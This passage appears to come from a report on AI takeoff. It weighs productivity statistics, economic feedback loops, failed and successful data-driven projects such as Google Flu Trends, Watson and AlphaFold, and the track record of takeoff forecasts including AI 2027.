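Gains are harder to find outside software. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of the executives said it had not affected labour productivity over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, a useful gain but far short of a takeoff.

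In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues got a more positive answer from nearly 750 corporate executives, who reported gains and expected larger ones in 2026. Both surveys can be right, because a few firms with large gains can make the average positive even when most firms have none.

National statistics are even harder to interpret. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, which is fairly fast. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and equipment together, grew by only 0.07 percent after adjusting for how hard people and machines were working. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and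 that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread, but they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

Building data centres has had a more visible effect, though smaller than many reports suggested. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Furman warned at the time that growth would probably have come from other sources without the boom. His calculation also did not subtract imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output.

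Furman (2026) made a fuller estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, using the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports made up about 1 percentage point of that. The spending had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Higher share prices also encouraged people to spend more, which brought the boom's total effect to about 0.6 percent.

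These estimates count only spending, not AI's effect on productivity, so they would be the same if the data centres stood idle. Furman also sees some signs of productivity gains, but calls them "debatable and not large".

### What such figures can show about a takeoff

All these figures come from a world without a takeoff, so they can't directly show what one would do. But they are evidence against the idea that better AI quickly and automatically makes the economy more productive, because AI has improved greatly since 2022 and output has barely responded. Anyone who expects the next improvement to have a much larger effect needs to explain what will be different.

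One possible explanation is that if AI can do nine-tenths of a job, the employer still has to pay a person to do the rest, and perhaps to check the AI's work. A model that can do the whole job removes that cost, so the economic response could rise suddenly once models reach that point. The figures also lag behind the technology. Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey in January 2026, before the steepest rise in the share of research that Anthropic's models completed with little supervision.

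The AI Futures Project expects a hard takeoff to begin inside AI companies, which are a small part of the economy, so GDP could look normal a month beforehand. Flat productivity statistics are therefore weak evidence that no takeoff is coming, though they are good evidence that one is not already transforming the economy.

Changes in the gap between coding and finished software could be more informative than its size. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, a little over a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, a sixth as much. If narrow gains were spilling over more easily as AI improved, that fraction should have risen. Its fall looks more like the negative superelasticity that Cunningham and colleagues describe. But the comparison is rough, because the newest tools have had the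 least time to affect finished products. Future agents may also take over reviewing and releasing software.

### When output pays for more computing power

Growth economists study what conditions explosive growth in output would require. In an ordinary economy, building more machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of workers hardly changes. If machines contribute 40 percent of production and workers 60 percent, doubling only the machines raises output by about 32 percent.

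AI could change this by turning labour into something people can manufacture. In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, compared it to discovering a way to make more land in any city. If AI and robots could do every job, doubling them would double output. The economy could reinvest part of that output in more AI and robots and keep growing at a steady percentage rate, even with no new ideas. If technology also kept improving, growth would accelerate. But as in research, a single essential task that only people can do would prevent this.

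Smith thinks this matters even if intelligence has limits. People may already be near the best possible performance at forecasting elections or giving advice, because the world is too chaotic for anyone to do much better. A million extra workers of human ability would still produce a great deal, though many tasks would also require robots.

Full automation isn't necessary for an acceleration, because higher output also pays for more AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use a general result by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues to add this economic feedback to the research loop. Progress accelerates by itself if

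research loop + training loop + research-computing loop > 1

In the research loop, described in earlier sections, better algorithms lead to better AI researchers. In the training loop, better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, and these improve AI. In the research-computing loop, the extra output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms.

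In the earlier calibration, a fourfold uplift gave the research loop a strength of 0.56, so the two economic loops would have to supply roughly 0.44 to bring the total to 1. They would do so if each additional ECI point raised output by about 4.5 percent, assuming that spending on computing power rises in proportion to output, that computing power accounts for half of research effort, and that extra data plays no part.

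The economy as a whole is far from that. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years. Claude models recently gained 16 ECI points in well under three years. Even if the next 16 points took the full three years, each point would add only about 0.05 percent to output, roughly a ninetieth of what the loop needs.

The result is different if "output" means the revenue of AI companies, an interpretation that Cunningham and colleagues also allow. Revenue has been tripling every year. If models gain 16 points in that time, revenue grows by about 7 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Not all of that growth comes from better models, since many customers are only now starting to use abilities that AI has had for some time. But the result suggests that the economic loop can be strong for a few companies long before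 it is noticeable in GDP.

This kind of loop weakens as the industry grows. By Furman's figures, the United States already spends about 2.5 percent of GDP on data centres and their equipment, and three more triplings would bring that to about two-thirds. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a much lower projection for spending on the AI buildout, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. For spending to go far beyond that, AI would have to raise output in the rest of the economy, where its measured effect is still tiny.

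The economic loops are also slow, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their main calibration. Customers have to find uses for a better model before it earns more, and companies then have to order chips, find electricity and build data centres. The loops could therefore drive a soft takeoff over a decade or more, but they could add little to a takeoff that lasted only a year.

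## What failed data-driven projects show

Some sceptics of a hard takeoff argue from history rather than economics. Google promised to track influenza through web searches, IBM promised computers that would help to eradicate cancer, and European neuroscientists promised to simulate a human brain. All three projects relied on large amounts of data and computing power, and all fell far short. These sceptics see a hard takeoff as another such promise that will probably disappoint too.

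The comparison is persuasive only if what went wrong in those projects could also go wrong when AI improves AI, so the details of each failure matter.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu by the share of doctor's visits in which patients have flu-like symptoms. Its figures arrive one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, proposed estimating this share within about a day by counting Google search queries.

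Researchers at Google took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and measured how closely each one had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness since 2003. They used the best 45 to estimate those figures. On 42 later weeks set aside for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 is a perfect match. Google published the estimates online as Flu Trends.

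Testing so many searches is risky because some will closely match the flu season by luck. If an irrelevant search has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 50 out of 50 million will, which is more than the 45 that Ginsberg and colleagues kept. Searches about high-school basketball made the top 100 because the basketball season runs through the winter. The 45 they kept all concerned illness, but a search for a cold remedy may also follow the winter more closely than it follows the flu.

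Flu Trends missed the swine flu pandemic that began in spring 2009. Google revised the model, but from August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's. Projecting the CDC's delayed figures forward would have been more accurate, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

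Changes to Google's own search engine were the most likely cause. In 2011 it began to suggest related searches, and in 2012 to list possible illnesses when people typed in symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both changes probably led more people to search for flu treatments whether or not they had flu, but the model still relied on the earlier relationship between searches and flu cases. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that a panic or a drug recall could cause false alerts, and that the system should not replace ordinary surveillance.

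The searches did contain useful information. Combining them with the CDC's late figures cut the average error to 0.23 points, a quarter less than with the late figures alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that the problems of Flu Trends are not inherent in work with big data.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Two years later MD Anderson (2013), a cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". The system was meant to read patients' records alongside the medical literature and suggest treatments and clinical trials, starting with leukaemia.

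After more than four years and $62 million, no doctor was using the IBM system to treat patients. CIO, a magazine for technology managers, reported that university auditors found the hospital had extended IBM's contract 12 times and had switched to new patient-record software that the system could not read. The project had also expanded from one blood disease to several kinds of leukaemia and then lung cancer. MIT Technology Review reported that a contract that started at $2.4 million grew to $39 million.

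The auditors examined only purchasing and contracts and expressly gave no opinion on whether the technology worked, so the audit is good evidence of poor management but weak evidence about AI. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, defended it in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* as a technical success and a research experiment.

A related product, Watson for Oncology, is more informative because IBM sold it to dozens of hospitals. The medical news site STAT investigated it in *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, which Scientific American published. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, told the system which treatments they preferred for which patients. It did not learn from whether those patients lived or died. A system built this way can spread one hospital's judgement to places with few specialists,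 but it cannot discover better treatments. Chin told STAT that discovering them would take far more data, because even 10,000 lung cancer patients is a small number once researchers divide them by how they respond.

In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by the system, and that doctors and engineers had trained it on hypothetical cases. Fortune (2018) reported that IBM disputed this account and that no patients were harmed.

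Most studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often its advice agreed with the doctors'. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 of them and found agreement ranging from 23 to 96 percent. The result depends partly on what counts as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found 82 percent agreement when it included options that the system listed only "for consideration", and 53 percent when it counted only the ones the system recommended.

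Even perfect agreement between Watson and doctors would not prove that Watson's advice was good. In South Korea, agreement on advanced bowel cancer fell from 64 to 20 percent after health insurance began to pay for newer drugs. Doctors started prescribing them, but nobody had updated Watson, which still favoured the old ones. Some studies found that patients lived longer if their treatment matched Watson's advice. But advanced disease makes survival less likely and, in some cancers, also makes a match less likely, which could explain the result.

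In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell part of its health business for more than $1 billion (Bloomberg, *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion*, 2022).

### The Human Brain Project

In a 2009 talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. Four years later the European Commission made his Human Brain Project one of its two flagship research programmes. The project's central aim, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), was to simulate the brain's tens of billions of nerve cells and their connections on a computer. Markram's approach was to collect what biologists knew about individual cells, fill the gaps with statistical rules, and run everything together on a supercomputer.

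In July 2014, 154 European neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter about the Human Brain Project, and more than 750 people eventually signed it. They wrote that the project was "not on course", as quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*. They objected to how its leaders made decisions and to plans to cut back research on how the brain produces thought and behaviour. Many also thought simulation was premature and, as Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported, wanted more basic research first.

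The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. In 2015, Markram's team in Switzerland had published a simulation of a small piece of rat brain with about 31,000 nerve cells. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The project also received less money than planned, €607 million instead of €1 billion, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

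The Human Brain Project did produce other things, including 3,137 publications listed in its closing brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the strongly positive conclusion of a panel that reviewed the project's ten years for the Commission. EBRAINS, the research platform that grew out of the project, has an interest in good news, but the panel was independent. The project may well have been worth its cost, even though it missed the goal it was funded to reach.

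More computing power would not have been enough, because nobody knew which details of a nerve cell a simulation had to include. Researchers could compare simulations of small pieces of brain with laboratory recordings, but there was no cell-by-cell recording of a whole human brain to check a full simulation against.

### COVID-19 scans

Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce and slow, but most hospitals could take a chest X-ray in minutes. Hundreds of research teams trained neural networks to recognise the disease in chest images or to predict how ill a patient would become, and many reported excellent accuracy.

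Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues reviewed this work in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They found 2,212 papers from January to October 2020. After they removed those that were off topic or left out basic information about their methods, 62 remained. None of the 62 described a model fit for use with patients.

The images were the usual problem. Many teams took their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a public collection of children aged one to five. A network can separate those two groups perfectly by recognising children, without learning anything about the virus. Other teams unknowingly used collections that contained duplicates, so a network could be tested on the same images it was trained on. Driggs also described a model that had learned to detect whether patients were lying down. Very ill patients often can't stand for a scan,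 so posture predicted severe illness in the training data.

Unlike IBM or Markram, most of these teams had made no grand promises. They were in a hurry and used the images they could get. Testing each model on patients from a different hospital would have exposed many of the mistakes, but few did.

### Cyc

Cyc is a useful contrast because its founder didn't trust machines to learn from data, at least at first. It also comes closer to the idea of a takeoff than the other cases do.

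In the late 1970s and early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb and could change them, including the rules it used to find new rules. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat won a national war-game tournament with fleets Eurisko had helped design. But the program's self-improvement gradually stopped. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge of the world to keep producing good ideas.

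In 1984 Lenat therefore started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. His staff entered everyday knowledge as logical statements, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it could read ordinary text and learn mostly by itself. He hoped to reach that point in the 1990s. Decades later Cyc contained tens of millions of statements and had some commercial customers, but it still wasn't learning mostly by itself.

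In their 2008 debate, Hanson defended Cyc against Yudkowsky in a post called *I Heart CYC*. He thought Lenat had drawn a reasonable lesson from Eurisko, that a mind's power comes mostly from how much it knows and much less from a clever design. If so, no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, because it would have to collect all that knowledge first. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. He argued that a program that stores the statement "cats are animals" has two labels and a link between them, and that adding millions more labels does not give it any understanding of cats.

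Later events partly support both views. Language models acquired common sense by learning from text, and the hand-written statements played almost no part, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But the models needed an enormous amount of text, which fits Hanson's view that knowledge matters more than any single insight. The companies used text that other people had already written, so collecting it took much less time than Hanson had feared.

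Lenat's mistake is also relevant to current estimates of the feedback loop. He believed progress would become self-sustaining past some threshold, but he had no way to measure how far away that threshold was. Cunningham and colleagues at least have a number to estimate, although they know its inputs only roughly.

### Which causes apply to AI research

Five causes account for most of what went wrong in these projects, and several of the projects suffered from more than one.

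| Cause | Projects it harmed |
|---|---|
| A proxy drifted away from what it stood for | Flu Trends, Watson |
| Training data differed from real cases | COVID-19 scans, Watson |
| Checks against reality were slow or missing | Watson, COVID-19 scans, Human Brain Project |
| Nobody understood the mechanism well enough | Human Brain Project, Cyc |
| Funding depended on large promises | Human Brain Project, Watson |

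Drifting proxies are a danger in AI research. Benchmark scores are a proxy for ability, much as searches were a proxy for flu, and the companies that use the scores also change what the scores measure by training models on similar tasks. If a company's model gained five ECI points after such training, an economist using the earlier calibration of 9 percent per point would expect about 54 percent more research effort. But if the model had improved only on tasks like those in the tests, the true gain could be close to zero.

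The damage could also spread further than it did with Flu Trends, where one week's mistake didn't corrupt the search engine. AI systems that choose experiments by a flawed score will pass the flaw on to the models they help build. Some goals in AI research, however, can be measured directly rather than through a proxy. If the aim is to train a model in fewer hours, for example, researchers can count the hours.

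Chance matches are a related problem but much easier to fix. Suppose AI agents try a million useless changes to a training program, and one in a thousand looks like an improvement by chance. Rerunning those thousand false discoveries with fresh random numbers would leave about one. Ginsberg and colleagues would have had to wait for more flu seasons to repeat their test. AI systems still have to do the second run, however, and in TasteVal, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

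Unrepresentative data should cause less trouble in AI research than it did in medicine, because an AI company can test its training program by running it on the same chips, and often with the same data, that it will use later. The nearest equivalent to the COVID-19 mistake is assuming an idea that works on a small model will also work on a large one. The problem is harder to avoid with data about research itself. A company that trains models to do research will have records from its own staff, who share methods and habits, so the models could end up copying one laboratory's preferences as Watson copied one hospital's.

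The biggest difference between AI research and the failed projects is how quickly results can be checked. An oncologist may wait five years to learn whether a treatment worked, whereas a small training experiment can produce a result within hours. Mistakes like those that lasted for years in Watson could therefore be found in a day. But a fast check helps only if someone acts on it. The CDC's figures contradicted Flu Trends almost every week for two years before Google announced changes. Other parts of AI research have no fast check, including the kind of open-ended questions that agents handled badly in the shadow evaluations.

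AI can improve without a good understanding of how intelligence works, so the lack of one is a weaker objection to a hard takeoff than it seems. Markram needed to understand the brain because he wanted to copy it. Developers of language models understand little of what happens inside their models, but improve them by trying changes and keeping those that help. Markram's failure does count against one of Bostrom's reasons to expect fast progress, which is that the first human-level AI might be a simulated brain. Poor understanding could also matter later if trial and error stops producing gains and further progress requires a theory nobody has.

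Dependence on promises applies fully to AI companies, which need to raise vast sums and can excite investors with talk of a coming intelligence explosion. This is a good reason to discount what they say about themselves, but it has little bearing on whether the explosion will happen, because people can exaggerate about things that are true. Unlike the Human Brain Project, AI companies also have customers who pay for what the models do now. Some of the evidence comes from outsiders such as METR.

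### Projects that proved the doubters wrong

Examples of success are just as easy to collect. In the 1980s many biologists opposed a plan to read all three billion letters of human DNA because they thought the work would be dull and would take money from better research. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. After eight years, researchers had completed less than a tenth of the sequence, which seemed to prove the critics right. But sequencing machines were getting faster and cheaper, and the project finished in April 2003, two years early, for about $2.7 billion. It covered about 92 percent of the genome. Researchers finished the rest, much of it highly repetitive, in 2022.

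The Human Genome Project's medical promises have been only partly fulfilled. In 2000, when a first draft of the genome was ready, President Bill Clinton predicted a revolution in the treatment of most or all human diseases. Sequencing has since transformed the diagnosis of rare inherited conditions and the choice of treatment for some cancers, but progress against common diseases has been much slower. The project met its narrow goal of sequencing the genome, which anyone could check by counting letters, but the broader medical goal depended on biology that nobody yet understood. AI could likewise succeed at narrow tasks while progressing more slowly on broad ones.

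Google DeepMind's AlphaFold solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, which had occupied biologists for half a century. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. DeepMind trained a neural network on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already worked out. In 2020, it entered AlphaFold in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. Many experts had expected the problem to take much longer to solve. DeepMind succeeded without a complete theory of how proteins fold, and AlphaFold did not provide one.

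AlphaFold had reliable training data, thanks to decades of work by biologists that cost billions of dollars, and it was tested in a contest where it could not succeed by recognising something irrelevant in the test set. The COVID-19 models had neither advantage. These conditions are rare, and AI companies have them for only some research problems.

Language models are the most relevant of these successes to the question of a takeoff. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense in which a program must work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone should not be enough to find it. Levesque and others thought that a machine would need real knowledge of the world to pass, and Cyc's staff had been typing in such knowledge for decades.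 By 2019 a language model trained mainly to fill in missing words answered about 90 percent of these questions correctly.

Language models have also been tested on recommending cancer treatments, as Watson was. In the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, an early version of ChatGPT agreed with doctors about 16 percent of the time on ten breast cancer patients. ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus later agreed with doctors 93 percent of the time on 171 prostate cancer patients. The patients and scoring differed, so the two figures are a poor measure of progress, and agreement is as weak a test here as it was for Watson. But the general-purpose models came close to the doctors' decisions without the years of hand training that IBM's product had needed.

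### What an analogy can prove

Flu Trends, Watson and the Human Brain Project failed, while the genome project, AlphaFold and language models succeeded. Anyone who picks either group as evidence already knows how those projects ended, so neither group shows how likely the next project is to succeed. Forecasters face the same difficulty whenever they choose past cases to compare with a new one.

Roberts and colleagues avoided this problem within their own subject by setting their search terms and standards before counting every study that met them. If 62 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 5 percent. Many teams used the same images, so the attempts weren't fully independent, but the figure is still informative. It applies only to hurried work on medical images in 2020, and nobody has made a comparable count for large promises about data and computing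 power.

Even a fair count of failures would be evidence against a hard takeoff only if those failures were more likely in a world where hard takeoffs are impossible. Flu Trends would have gone wrong in either world, because its errors came from changes to a search engine and had nothing to do with whether AI can improve AI. The same is true of Watson's contracts and the children's X-rays. Naam's comparison between designing minds and simulating molecules was more relevant, because it concerned the difficulty of the task itself.

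Eurisko and Cyc are better evidence, because Lenat expected each of them to improve itself, and neither kept improving. But they are only two projects, both led by Lenat, and he built Eurisko on computers far weaker than a modern phone. They show that a program can begin to improve itself and then stop, which Yudkowsky's "fizzle" and several of the growth equations also allow.

A single example can still refute a general rule. Watson shows that a famous AI system with a large budget won't necessarily transform any field it enters, and AlphaFold shows that machines can sometimes solve a problem before people have a theory of it. The failures also suggest questions to ask about a new claim of rapid self-improvement, such as whether the gains hold up on tasks that the developers did not choose, and how long a mistake could go unnoticed.

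## How takeoff is forecast and how the forecasts have fared

Forecasters estimate the date or probability of takeoff in two main ways. The outside view, which Hanson preferred in his debate with Yudkowsky, bases the estimate on the record of similar cases. The inside view bases it on a model of how AI research works, with a separate estimate for each part. Forecasters have used both for decades, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

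### Farming, factories and electricity

Hanson based his outside-view forecast on the growth of the world economy. He roughly estimated that the economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Farming sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 60 times. If AI brought a third speedup of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also noted that each change took less time than the economy had previously needed to double, so the next should take less than about 15 years. That is consistent with either a hard or a soft takeoff.

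Comparing AI with electricity gives a very different forecast. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since about 1870, and electricity, cars, computers and the internet did not permanently change that rate. If AI is like these technologies, the best forecast is that growth will hardly speed up.

Both forecasts use real data, but farming and industry are the only two changes of their size in history, which is far too few to establish statistically which group AI belongs to. The forecaster has to choose the group based on an opinion about AI, and that opinion largely determines the result.

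Fitting a single curve to all of history avoids this choice. David Roodman did so in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, using estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. His equation had a finite-time singularity, with a median date of 2047. The 1960 population model that Thorstad cited used a similar method and put the singularity on Friday, November 13, 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. The 1960 equation had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, but those data gave no sign of the slowdown in population growth that began within about a decade, mainly because parents were having fewer children.

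### How rare sudden jumps are

By 2020, the research group AI Impacts had examined a different set of cases, 38 technological trends, many chosen because someone had suggested they contained a jump. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, in one step. The first nuclear weapons brought thousands of years' worth, measured by explosive power per kilogram. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any ship before it.

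Large jumps are therefore possible but unusual. They are rarer than the ten in 38 that AI Impacts found, because it looked where jumps seemed likely. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. The first atomic bombs were so expensive that explosive power per dollar probably did not jump.

This record counts against the idea that a single missing insight will suddenly produce superintelligence, which was one of Bostrom's reasons to expect fast progress. It bears less directly on recursive self-improvement, because that would involve many steps in quick succession and none of the 38 technologies did the research that improved it.

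### Biological anchors

The most influential inside-view forecast of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that could transform the world, based on biological reference points such as the computing power of a human brain or all the brain activity in the history of evolution. She then projected when effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would reach that amount. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

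*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later data. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. But she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by 30 percent a year, and it grew by about 200 percent. Because of this and some smaller errors, she forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

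Cotra's model had to close a roughly trillionfold gap, which takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The difference was larger in her model because she expected spending growth to slow later, so each year of delay also slowed the rest of the climb. According to the essay, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have moved her forecast about two decades earlier, very close to present ones. John Crox did a similar check on a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, which added feedback from AI to AI research. Replacing Davidson's inputs with measured ones moved the date from 2043 to 2030, though nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right.

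Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source measured how quickly researchers reduced the computing power needed to match an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2020 that system was easy to match, and efficiency gains tend to be larger for harder targets, as Gundlach and colleagues later found with the transformer. She also rounded the figure down, reasonably arguing that researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks with clear scores.

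The model's central date was wrong, which is forgivable in a forecast this difficult. Its bigger failure was giving less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used single values for important inputs that should have been ranges. Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he expected a new approach to AI to overtake it. Progress has instead come mostly from scaling up the existing approach, as Cotra assumed, but Yudkowsky was right that her date was too late.

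Takeoff models are at least as vulnerable to this kind of error. A mistake within Epoch's range for the returns to research in image recognition could change the forecast from an intelligence explosion to progress that slows down, rather than just shifting the date.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known detailed forecast of a hard takeoff is *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting the next five years of AI that, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, later read like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

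The scenario follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The table's last column compares the pace of algorithmic progress with the pace people would achieve without AI.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Do much of the coding | 1.9 times |
| March 2027 | Automate coding | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Outperform the best human researchers | About 50 times |

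The company works at fifty times the normal pace, making a year of progress every week, and has superintelligence by about the end of 2027. Going from automated coding to superintelligence takes roughly nine months, so this is a hard takeoff.

Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, which can happen when a forecast has a long tail of distant years. One co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

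AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used two methods to predict when the first milestone, a "superhuman coder", would arrive. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the task length a superhuman coder would need to handle. The other predicted when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, and then added time for the ways real work is harder than a benchmark. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of 2027 with the first method (80 percent range 2025 to 2039) and 2028 with the second (2025 to beyond 2050). Both ranges are wide enough to include most or all of the late 2030s.

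### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined the roughly 300 lines of code behind the AI 2027 forecast. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objected most strongly to the curve for time horizons. In one version of the curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before.

A series that shrinks this way reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes 5 months. If AI needs 10 more doublings to become a superhuman coder, it gets there in about 33 months. If present AI were a thousand times worse, it would need 20 doublings, but they would take only about 44 months. With doublings of constant length, the two cases would take 50 and 100 months. titotal found that the model's forecasts barely depended on how good AI already was, even though they were based on measurements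 of AI.

The AI Futures Project expected shorter doublings because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings might be easier than earlier ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't show why the figure should be 10 percent. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises the critique, describes an earlier experiment with the code that set the chance of such a curve to about zero, but still argues that flawed models can help people plan.

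Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match between the model and past data. He has a point, since a rough model can be useful without fitting every old measurement. But an assumption that largely determines the answer needs better support than this one had. By then, Lifland had updated the time-horizon model, which moved its median from 2027 to 2029. titotal considered this an improvement but thought most of the objections still applied.

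### Behind the scenario, then ahead of it

The forecasters revised their estimates again in December 2025. Their new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the median date for full coding automation three to five years later than their April forecast had. Most of the change came from a better model of how AI speeds up research, and less from AI developments since April.

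*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. A simple average across them gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Progress on the coding time horizon was at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of the model, but only 66 percent of the pace on the group's originally published graph, which contained an error.

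By April 2026, better coding models had moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI good enough at coding that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put actual progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also introduced a simpler way to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and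 gives a date in spring 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030. The method is easier to follow than the old one but not necessarily more reliable, because the figures for the present uplift and its growth both come largely from surveys and judgement.

The August model also included the time needed to train a new AI system with each improvement, which the earlier version had left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, which is consistent with Ord's argument about generation time.

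Three months later the forecasts moved much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, and concluded that reality was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's figures cover only algorithmic progress, while the 1.7 also includes progress from more training compute. If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, algorithms must be improving about 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times in the scenario at the end of 2026.

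Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. All the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. The forecasters' separate calculations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland's earlier median had been about 2030.

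The group deserves credit for publishing its errors. But changes to a model pushed its forecast dates several years later, and then the group moved them about three years earlier, mainly because of one report on one company. Such swings suggest that the true uncertainty is large.

### Why Naam and Mowshowitz disagree

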